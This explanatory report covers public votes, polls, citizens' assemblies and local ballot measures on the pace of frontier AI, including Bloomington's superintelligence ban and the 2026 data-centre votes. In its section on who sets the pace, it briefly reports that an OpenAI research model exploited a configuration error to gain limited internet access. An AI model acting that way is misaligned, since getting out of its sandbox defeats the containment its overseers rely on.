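# Public votes and citizens' assemblies on the pace of AI development

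## What would it mean for the public to decide the pace of AI?

As of early December 2026, there was no known national or state vote on how fast companies may develop AI. Citizens' assemblies, in which residents picked by lottery hear evidence and make recommendations, have considered AI in several places, but only in an advisory role.

The question concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The pace of development is how fast these companies train and release more capable models, including whether anyone may slow, pause or stop the training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, defines pacing more narrowly as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level come into being within a given jurisdiction. Anyone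 drafting a ballot question based on that definition would have to specify both the capability level and the jurisdiction.

Steven Boykey Sidley, a professor in Johannesburg, argued for a public vote in a column for the South African outlet Daily Maverick in early 2026. He pointed out that nobody held a referendum before companies put AI systems in front of billions of people, but admitted that he had no idea what question to put on the ballot. Anyone who shares his aim would need to decide how much legal force the public's answer should carry and what exactly it would apply to.

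### From consultation to binding vote

The main forms of public participation, in rising order of legal force, are these:

| Form | Who takes part | What the result can support | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Anyone who chooses to answer a request for views | A record of the arguments and who makes them | Any estimate of how common a view is |
| Opinion poll | A sample meant to resemble the population | What people say when a pollster asks them cold | What they would think after learning more |
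| Mini-public | A small group that a lottery selects | What a cross-section concludes after evidence and discussion | A mandate from the millions who took no part |
| Advisory referendum | Every voter who turns out | The electorate's stated preference | A legal duty on the government to act |
| Binding referendum | Every voter who turns out | A decision with the force of law | Authority beyond the jurisdiction that voted |

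The term "mini-public" covers citizens' assemblies, the smaller citizens' juries, and deliberative polls, in which researchers survey a random sample of people before and after they receive a briefing and discuss the issue. A legislature can call a referendum, or voters can force one through a citizens' initiative, a proposal that goes on the ballot if enough people sign a petition for it.

The ranking is less exact among the weakest mechanisms. Consultations, polls and mini-publics do not bind anyone, but the law sometimes requires an agency to consider the comments it receives in a consultation, whereas a poll creates no such duty. An advisory referendum also leaves a government legally free to ignore the result, although doing so can be politically very hard. The United Kingdom's 2016 vote to leave the European Union was not legally binding, but Parliament carried it out.

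Polls on AI show why the form of the question matters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered US voters. Half thought AI was moving too fast, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public should decide AI's future, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. Yet the same respondents ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll was commissioned by a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a defeated congressional candidate and a target of the AI industry's political spending. Two months later, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Opinion may have moved in between, but ranking 13 issues against one another is also a different task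 from agreeing that one of them matters, and the pollster chooses which question to ask. A government also can't infer what the public would decide about AI from a majority who think the public should decide.

### What a decision would act on

A government could change the pace of AI in four ways: by regulating the training of models, regulating their release, banning superintelligence, or changing the supply of data centres and power.

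A model acquires most of its abilities during training, and regulators can measure the scale of training in compute, the number of arithmetic operations the computers carry out. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced companion bills in the US Congress that would pause work on systems above 10^25 training operations until a federal safety and review process is running. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Both bills are in committee. An inspector can apply a compute threshold before the model exists, but compute is only a proxy for capability. As methods improve, developers get a better model from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold gradually stops matching what voters had in mind.

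A rule on release applies later, when a company offers a finished model to customers. The US government has already intervened at this stage. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models had gone offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does.

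Under a rule that restricts only public release, a company can still use a model internally to write code and help build its successor. In September, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, but he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

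Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. A ban would prohibit building it but leave today's AI products on sale. After the November elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause on advanced AI development, and a new federal AI department. As Landes points out, these are separate requests. An earlier statement published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety put the number of signatories at over 50,000.

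Wording would be a serious problem for a ballot question on the pace of AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that on 29 September President Trump ordered the US government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. Under that usage, a measure that banned "superintelligence" without defining it could cover AI in general.

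Of the things that affect the pace of AI, ordinary voters have the most direct influence over data centres and their electricity, because local governments already control land use. American communities voted on dozens of data-centre measures in November 2026. A local refusal slows frontier training only if the company cannot build elsewhere, and it also affects computing unrelated to frontier models.

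A voter can support some limits on AI and reject others without contradicting herself. Suppose she lives beside a proposed data centre, uses a chatbot at work and has read about AI agents breaking into computer systems. She might oppose the data centre because it could raise her electricity bill, see no reason to cap training runs, want government testing before release, and favour a permanent ban on superintelligence. An electrician who lives nearby might welcome the data centre for the work and agree with her about everything else.

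Public figures divide the levers in the same way. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, reports that polling result alongside a prediction from Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, that "Data centers will be built." Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants to slow progress at the frontier but opposes a stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks Congress for speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. That proposal doesn't fit neatly under any of the four levers, because it would govern how a company uses a new model internally after training, whether or not the company releases it.

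A vote on one way of slowing AI is poor evidence of what voters think about another. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that voters who rejected data centres want a pause on AI itself. Landes reads the same votes as decisions about utility bills, noise and strained infrastructure. Some voters surely had AI in mind, but the measures concerned data centres, and the vote totals don't show how many people voted for each reason.

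### Who sets the pace now

Company executives and boards make most of these choices, and governments, chiefly the American one, make the rest. In 2026 many people inside the companies said openly that this arrangement was not working. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. They made the request because of competition between labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety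 slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that progress might soon require a slowdown and that no single lab could slow down alone without falling behind competitors.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It begins with outside evaluators who have employee-like access to every frontier company, followed by common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei specified that pacing does not mean halting training. He also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", but his plan gives voters no role alongside evaluators, companies and governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised evaluators the same access. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that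 Trump refused to slow down and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

Days later OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, after patching software and tightening network restrictions, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what to repair and when the repairs were good enough. There was little outside checking. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. OpenAI told them it had patched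 those affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

The US government's main response that month was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. It is one page long and not legally enforceable. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies agree to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. None of these measures limits how fast the companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

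On 30 November, Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model, the longest and most expensive stage, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, smaller-scale research continued, and the company will extend the delay if security work falls short, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source that mixes news with hostile commentary, adds that Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models and that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. If the Google count is right, it illustrates the employees' point that one company's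 restraint does not slow its rivals.

Critics object more to who controls the pauses than to the pauses themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he proposes to regulate, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, when the labs engage them and define the thresholds they use. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly independent of both labs and states. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the commitment to give evaluators access but judges that the labs are not giving all the access promised. Amodei concedes that no one should trust self-regulation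 by large technology companies as a complete solution.

For now, Americans influence the pace of AI through the people they elect. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Three frontier AI bills have been proposed, one of them still a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Any bill would still face a president who has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry" (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Meanwhile, a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

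## Has any electorate voted on AI development itself?

No national or state electorate is known to have voted on AI development itself. The closest case is a ban on superintelligence in the university city of Bloomington, Indiana. Seven city councillors, rather than residents, voted on the ban, and the mayor vetoed it 15 days later.

### Where a public vote could have come from

Switzerland has held no known vote on the pace of AI, although 100,000 signatures collected within 18 months force a national vote on a constitutional change there, even if the government opposes it. The European Union's closest equivalent, the European Citizens' Initiative, can't lead to a public vote. If a million people sign, with enough of them in at least seven member states, the European Commission must consider the request and reply, but it may refuse. One such initiative, Reclaim Your Face, sought a ban on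 biometric mass surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places, but fell far short of a million signatures. The ban would have restricted one use of AI and left companies free to train more capable models.

The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, but about half the states allow citizens' initiatives, and residents debate and vote on local questions at New England town meetings. Neither route is known to have produced a vote on the pace of AI. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, measures on data centres were the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot in the November 2026 elections.

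California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, looked likely to go further, but neither of two ballot measures proposed there concerned the pace of AI development. The first began as rival child-safety initiatives, one proposed in late 2025 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of media and technology, and the other filed by OpenAI. The two organizations merged them in January 2026. The combined measure, which was not on the November ballot, would have required AI companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and undergo independent safety audits, and would have banned advertising aimed at children. The second, filed by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, would have let the state reopen the company's move away from nonprofit control.

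Money may be part of the reason no one put the larger question to Californians. A proposed state law needed about 546,000 valid signatures to reach the 2026 ballot, and campaigns usually pay people to collect them. OpenAI could afford that, but a group that wanted to slow it down would have needed money from someone else.

### Bloomington's ban on superintelligence

In 2023, Bloomington councillor Dave Rollo asked the city council to call for a moratorium on general AI until its "alignment with human values and well-being is guaranteed". Indiana University, whose main campus is in the city, commented on the resolution, and Rollo withdrew it after an hour of debate (The B Square Bulletin, *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*).

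Three years later all nine councillors voted for a similar resolution, Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (10 June 2026). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that would match and then surpass human cognitive abilities in all domains. It urges federal representatives to impose a moratorium on AGI development unless there is a guarantee that AGI poses no extinction risk, and to seek international agreements on the same terms. It also asks other local governments to help warn of the risk. The mayor, Kerry Thomson, signed the resolution, which did not itself ban anything. A few residents spoke during public comment, according to *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards*, a report by the local public broadcaster, IPM.

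The council's reasons included a news report that Anthropic had called for a global pause five days earlier. By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive had rejected such a pause.

Rollo introduced the ban itself in October as an ordinance (a city law). The council passed it 7 to 0, with two members absent, on 4 November, the day after the midterm elections. It barred anyone from distributing or deploying superintelligence within city limits. According to *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), from the local radio station WBIW, the city could impose civil penalties or refer violations to the county prosecutor, and the council meant the ban to be temporary while state and federal law was lacking. The maximum fine was $2,500 a day for a continuing violation, according to *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing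 It* (2026), a hostile opinion piece on the conservative site RedState.

The Bloomington measure restricted the release of superintelligence in one city by covering its supply and use there. Supporters called it the first law in history to ban superintelligence, but a company could still have trained one and sold it everywhere else.

The draft gave residents a vote only on ending the ban. As RedState describes the clause, scientists would first have had to agree with 99.9999% certainty that the technology was safe, and then more than 95% of registered voters would have had to vote for repeal. Because the threshold applied to all registered voters, not voting would have had the same effect as voting to keep the ban. In a city with 10,000 registered voters, repeal would have needed at least 9,501 votes, so at 90% turnout it would have failed even if everyone who voted supported it.

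The June resolution cites the Future of Life Institute's statement, and Rollo's draft in effect set numerical thresholds for the statement's two conditions, scientific consensus and public support. The thresholds were so high that the ban would have been close to permanent, leaving voters little real choice but to confirm it.

Before the final vote, the council removed the 95% requirement and possible fines for people who merely use a superintelligent system, according to IPM's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*. "We're not going after the users," Rollo told IPM. RedState writes as if the repeal vote were still in the law. IPM is more reliable on this point because its reporter interviewed Rollo and explained what the amendments changed.

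According to RedState, Indiana's Home Rule Act, which the city relied on to pass the ban, doesn't allow a city to hold an election unless the state legislature has expressly authorised it. If so, the clause's repeal vote might never have been lawful, and the council would have faced the same obstacle if it had wanted to ask residents about the ban in the first place.

Rollo admitted that the city could not enforce the ban for now, because experts disagree about what counts as superintelligence and when it will arrive. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared the ban to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong", with no way of telling which drugs those are. He agreed that AI poses serious risks and needs regulation, but thought the city should start with things it controls, such as its rules for road cameras and for the technology its police buy.

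Rollo answered that enforcement had never been the main purpose, and said that fining OpenAI $2,500 a day would not matter. He wanted hundreds of cities to pass the same prohibition, until state and federal lawmakers had to take the subject seriously. He also thought a local law could give individuals grounds to sue AI companies for harm. The strategy is coherent, but it depends on other cities copying the law. Cate said that everyone he had sent the news to had laughed out loud, and a law that people laugh at may not be widely copied.

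On 19 November Thomson announced that she would not sign the ordinance. Under Indiana law, an ordinance that the mayor neither signs nor vetoes within 10 days counts as vetoed. WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026) carries her full statement. She accepted that increasingly autonomous AI carries risks that deserve serious consideration, but asked how the city would identify a violation and what authority it had to act on one. She was especially troubled that enforcement might mean monitoring private digital activity, just after the city had strengthened its protections against government surveillance. "Passing a law carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle," she said, which may explain why she signed the resolution in June but rejected the ordinance in November.

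Thomson also worried about discouraging researchers and entrepreneurs. Rollo had tried to head off that objection the night before by telling the council that the ban was "emphatically not" about anything local businesses or the university were using, and that superintelligence did not yet exist (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). His point is sound, but the ban had no technical boundary, so an investor would still have to guess how the city might later interpret it.

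The council could override the veto at its 2 December meeting with six of nine votes. Seven members had voted for the ordinance, so an override could pass even if one of them withdrew support. There was no available report of an override in early December, and Rollo had already told Askins that he hoped to work out a version the mayor would sign. Residents had no vote on the council's decision.

### Bills in Congress and Parliament

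Legislators elsewhere have proposed much stronger measures. The Sanders and Casar bills, still in committee, would apply to training itself. They will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. On 2 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and demanded a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026). The new Democratic majorities may be more receptive, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

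The British Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law unless the government makes time for them, and Parliament is not known to have passed his.

If any of these bills passed, elected representatives would have decided the matter. Voters could reward or punish them afterwards, but only by weighing AI against everything else those representatives had done.

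### What polls suggest a vote would show

Opinion polls give the best available guess at how a referendum would go, and most show support for caution. Their questions differ too much for the results to be simply averaged or read as a trend.

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults about superhuman AI. About 64% thought either that nobody should develop it until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% combines two positions, but a ballot measure would have to propose either a conditional halt or a permanent ban, and some supporters of a conditional halt would presumably vote against a permanent ban.

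In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 US adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Those who chose the rules were accepting slower development in exchange for something else they wanted, which for some may have been data security, so it would be a stretch to count them all as supporters of a pause.

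In January 2025, YouGov asked about 2,300 British adults whether they would support outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, and 60% said yes.

Whoever pays for a poll usually influences its questions. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition, and ControlAI, which commissioned the British poll, campaigns for strict limits on superintelligence. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused mainly on keeping the United States ahead in technology. It had little reason to want a large majority for going slower, yet its poll found the largest of the three. This makes it hard to attribute the general result to slanted questions, although they may well explain some of the difference in the size of the majorities.

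The evidence on pace is more limited for 2026. In the September poll for Alex Bores's organisation, half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, but a respondent could think that without supporting any particular remedy.

Another set of figures from the 2026 elections seems to show that voters hardly cared. The Cato Institute collected several of them:

| Poll | What it measured | Result for AI and data centres |
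|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October 2026 | Most important issue in the vote for Congress | Under 1% |
| Gallup, recent at the time of the election | Ranking of 11 issues | 10th, ahead of climate change |
| Ohio voters | Whether it was a crucial or major factor in the vote for Congress | 55% |
| Texas voters | The same | 57% |
| Mississippi voters | The same | 53% |

The figures of under 1% and 57% are compatible because they come from different questions. A "most important issue" question gives each person one choice, so a voter who ranks AI second adds nothing to its total. A "major factor" question covers one subject at a time, so a voter can call any number of subjects major. If 100 voters all cared most about the cost of living and also considered AI a major factor, AI would score 0% on the first question and 100% on the second.

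Both formats can also mislead. The single-choice question records only a voter's top concern, so it leaves out most concerns in an election dominated by the economy. Asking about issues one at a time tends to inflate their importance. A person who had not thought about AI all year may call it a major factor once an interviewer raises it, because it sounds important and agreeing is easy. The state figures also combine "crucial" and "major" answers and treat AI and data centres as one item, so the same 55% includes voters angry about their electricity bills and voters who fear human extinction.

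The Cato Institute adds that voters who called AI a crucial or major factor were more likely to have backed the Democratic candidate in those races. This doesn't establish that AI changed their votes, since Democrats may have been more willing to name it as a reason for a choice they would have made anyway. In the same three states, between 55% and 58% agreed that AI will hurt society, but that doesn't show what they would want done about it.

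For predicting a referendum, the low ranking matters less than it first appears. It helps to explain why candidates seldom win or lose on AI, and why nobody has raised the money to put the question on a ballot. Once it was there, though, voters wouldn't have to rank it against the price of food. They would get a separate question and could answer it in a few seconds, however little they had thought about AI before. (Whether an answer of that kind ought to settle the matter is a question about the competence of voters.)

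The issue's low priority among voters makes the poll results less secure. People change their minds more easily about things they have not thought hard about, and poll respondents have not yet heard the other side's advertisements. AI companies and their backers already spend heavily on elections, and they would have strong reason to spend on this one, warning of lost jobs and Chinese competition. On the 2025 figures, a measure that barred superintelligence until its developers could show it was safe would probably begin an American campaign with majority support. A permanent ban would begin with less. The polls do not show how much support either measure would keep until election day.

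## What did the 2026 local votes on data centres decide?

Between January and early November 2026, American voters decided at least 47 local ballot measures on data centres and chose tighter limits in 46. Most of the measures restrict future construction in a single town or city. A minority are outright bans, and none is known to regulate AI models.

The votes matter for frontier AI because its developers need very large data centres to train their models. The industry measures a site's size by the power it draws, in megawatts, and a single AI campus can draw several hundred or more.

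### Port Washington, Monterey Park and Augusta Township

The first vote was on 7 April in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a suburb of Milwaukee. In October 2025, the developer Vantage Data Centers had announced a $15 billion AI campus there with OpenAI and Oracle. Residents responded with a petition about subsidies. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, their measure requires the city to get voters' approval before creating a tax incremental district with a base value or project costs above $10 million. In such a district, a city uses the growth in property tax revenue to pay for the development that produced it. The measure passed with 66% of the vote, 2,710 to 1,371. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, called the vote the first of its kind.

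Fox News reported that the result did not stop the Vantage campus. The rule depends on the subsidy, so a factory that wanted the same one would also have to win a vote, and a data centre that asked for none would not. One of the organisers said her group opposed only development that the community had not understood and chosen. The mayor, Ted Neitzke, said in Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) that the thought of no development at all, and what that would do to the city's roads and high school, kept him awake.

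Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people near Los Angeles, went further on 2 June by asking voters to amend its land-use plan to ban data centres permanently, after a proposal for a 247,000-square-foot facility. Semafor, citing exit polls, put support at 86%. Early results also pointed to an easy win, Baustin (2026) reported in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*. Several neighbouring cities had already acted without a public vote. Montebello, El Monte and Baldwin Park had adopted temporary moratoriums, and Alhambra had banned data centres through its zoning code, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported.

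Residents of Augusta Township, Michigan, were due to vote in August on whether to uphold an ordinance that rezoned land for a proposed data centre. No report of the result was available in early December. Ballotpedia's tally after the November elections lists only one 2026 vote that favoured the industry, in North Dakota. If Augusta voted on schedule and the tally includes that vote, residents overturned the rezoning.

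### What the November measures required

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided another 41 local measures and favoured limits in 40, according to a law firm's analysis in the National Law Review (2026). About half were in Ohio. The measures had very different legal effects.

The strictest measures were bans, which two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, passed with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. A moratorium stops new projects for a set period, 180 days in some cases, which gives officials time to write rules. Some measures fall between the two. One in Kansas prohibits, for ten years, any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

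The most common approach, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on electricity demand, usually 25 megawatts. A company could still build an ordinary data centre under this cap, but not the kind of campus that AI developers want. Applied Digital's campus in Harwood, North Dakota, is designed for 280 megawatts, about 11 times as much. For frontier AI, then, a cap can have almost the same local effect as a ban. Critics say the 25-megawatt figure has no clear technical basis, is difficult to measure and relies on outdated data about the average facility.

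Other measures give residents a vote on individual projects. In Janesville, Wisconsin, 62.8% of voters (16,779 to 9,932) chose to require public approval for projects costing more than $450 million on the former General Motors and JATCO industrial sites. PJ Media, a conservative commentary site, took these figures from the county's unofficial tally. No data-centre proposal was pending by then, as the city council had let its agreement with a Colorado developer expire in June. In September the council had also adopted its own 12-month moratorium. The new rule covers any project above the cost threshold on the sites, including non-data-centre projects such as a car factory. City staff warned that the extra step could put off investors, who may prefer a city where officials can give them a firm answer sooner.

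Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, imposed a limit by rejecting a ballot question that would have allowed data centres in an area called the Eldorado Valley. The law firm's analysis mentions a community that declined to open public land to data centres, which is almost certainly Boulder City.

Some coverage presented these results as a wave of bans. The New Republic reported in its headline that all ten states had voted to ban data centres. No state voted on the question, and in the article the magazine counted at least six localities that banned construction. The news outlet Capital B reported that voters everywhere except Harwood had either banned data centres or halted all planned facilities. That is wrong for Janesville, where voters did neither, and for every place that adopted only a size limit. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, described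 all the measures as moratoriums.

### The exception in Harwood

Voters in Harwood, a town of about 940 people ten miles from Fargo, rejected Measure 2 by 325 votes to 105. The measure would have required independent reviews and public hearings for future large industrial projects. It would not have affected the $3 billion campus that Applied Digital was already building, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*, a Romanian report based on Business Insider's coverage. Javaid (2026), in *From data centers to abortion*, told NPR's listeners that Harwood was the only place that approved data centres, but Measure 2 did not ask residents to approve one. The mayor, Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, agreed that it was not a referendum on data centres.

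The campaign began because residents felt the town had rushed the project through. Construction started 21 days after the announcement, and Hankey had signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. He said the data centre would otherwise almost certainly have gone to Fargo, and Harwood would have received no tax from it. Michael Swartz, a software developer, and his group needed 40 signatures to put a measure on the ballot and collected 91 in three days.

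They then faced organised opposition. The regional chamber of commerce circulated material claiming that the measure would cost taxpayers an extra $300,000 to $544,000, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026), citing Fortune. A councilman warned that Applied Digital might try to detach its land from the town and take the tax revenue with it. Swartz objected to the ballot wording, which the town had written. He told The Straits Times (*US midterms*) that, based on that description, "even I would've voted no".

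Officials expect the campus to bring in about $1.65 million a year in property tax, six times what Harwood collected in 2024, according to Blueconomy's *Harwood, l’unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center*. Mark Kerkvliet, a longtime resident, said he came to support the project after the local electricity cooperative told him that the campus would not raise bills. He said he didn't like data centres or AI, but that the project was good for the town.

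### How many measures were there?

Reports give totals between 41 and 50 because they cover different periods and use different lists.

| Figure | Who counted | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | National Law Review and The New Republic | Measures on 3 November |
| 44 | Redbud Consulting, a firm that tracks ballot measures | Measures on 3 November that went for limits, out of 45 |
| 47 | Slade and colleagues | Measures on 3 November |
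| 47 | Ballotpedia | Measures decided in 2026 up to 4 November, 46 of them for limits |
| 50 | Ballotpedia | Measures on ballots in the whole of 2026, as a minimum |

Ballotpedia and Slade and colleagues both give a count of 47, but only by coincidence. Ballotpedia's count, reported by Chen (2026) in *Election results 2026*, includes earlier votes such as Port Washington's, while Slade and colleagues count only November votes. Slade and colleagues also report the results inconsistently, writing in one place that all but one had passed, with eight still being counted, and in another that 44 had passed. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) correctly gives Redbud's figure of 44 as the number of approved restrictions, but calls the firm "Rosebud".

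Sources disagree on whether there were 41, 45 or 47 measures on 3 November. The most likely reason is that each tracker has to decide which measures are about data centres. Those in Janesville and Harwood apply to any sufficiently large project, so one list might include them and another leave them out. There is no official national total to check against, because local and state officials certify each result separately. The figure of 41 is the safest, since the law firm reports that all the measures on its list have been counted.

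### Who voted, and who paid for the campaigns

Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on the November measures, of which 77%, or about 205,000, were for restriction. Only about one in 900 of the roughly 240 million Americans eligible to vote took part. A tenth of the votes came from Janesville.

No overall turnout rate is available, and calculating a meaningful one would require the number of registered voters in each place. Turnout in Harwood was clearly high, as the 430 votes equal nearly half of the town's population, including children. The November measures were on the same ballot as the congressional elections, so they probably reached many people who would have skipped a separate local vote.

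The places that voted are also a poor sample of the country. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B, so enough residents already cared about the subject to collect signatures, often because a developer had arrived. In Ohio, a statewide poll by Ohio Northern University in October found 55% of adults opposed to data-centre construction in their communities, while more than three quarters of voters in Urbana and Hubbard supported a complete ban. The local results overstate opposition across Ohio, although it is still the majority view there. Local opinion, the campaigns and who turned out could all have contributed to the gap.

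The most widely quoted claim about campaign money is that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 in trying to block the measures. It comes from Data Center Resistance, a group on the winning side, whose director said of the results, "They had the money, but we had the people." The claim came without a breakdown, and a lopsided ratio makes the victory more impressive. Capital B prints it just before Elon Musk's $474 million in election spending, but that money went to candidates and political groups. There does not seem to be an independent total for the ballot measures. In Harwood, Swartz paid for organising and advertising himself, so the imbalance there was probably real.

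### Petitions in court and projects already approved

A winning vote was not always final, and many petitions never reached a vote. Several business groups sued Port Washington after it put the measure on the ballot, warning that it would set a dangerous precedent. City officials largely agreed with the groups but said they had no choice. A judge let the vote go ahead but cautioned that a court could still invalidate the result, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026).

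A common legal question is whether voters have the right to decide the matter. American courts often let residents petition on legislative acts, which set general rules, but not on administrative ones, which apply existing rules to a particular case. In Edgerton, Kansas, a judge found that a petition for a ten-year ban on new data centres was legislative, so the city had to adopt it or put it to a vote. The council chose a special election in the spring, according to KSHB 41's *Edgerton voters to weigh in on 10-year data center ban*. In Independence, Missouri, residents wanted a vote on tax incentives for a data centre, but the city said its charter did not allow one, and a judge ruled against the residents.

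Other petitions also failed to bring about a vote. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the forms lacked legal descriptions of the properties. Campaigners in Joplin, Missouri, collected only about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the data-centre ordinance that residents had challenged, which removed the need for a vote. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass the same ordinance again at its next meeting, whereas waiting for a referendum would have suspended it for five months.

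These cases limit what can be concluded from the score of 40 out of 41, which covers only questions that got through the signature rules and the courts. It leaves out any measure that an industry kept off the ballot.

Even a valid restriction usually does not apply to existing projects. Vested rights often allow a developer with final approval to continue under the old rules, though some states also require work to have started. The details vary by state and by measure. In Edgerton, the council had already approved DAMAC Digital's plan to convert an empty warehouse into a data centre, and the city administrator said it was unclear how the proposed ban would affect it.

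The law firm adds that restrictions could benefit companies that already have their permits. If new capacity becomes harder to build, existing data centres face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents, which could make them more valuable.

### The Ohio petition and the December votes

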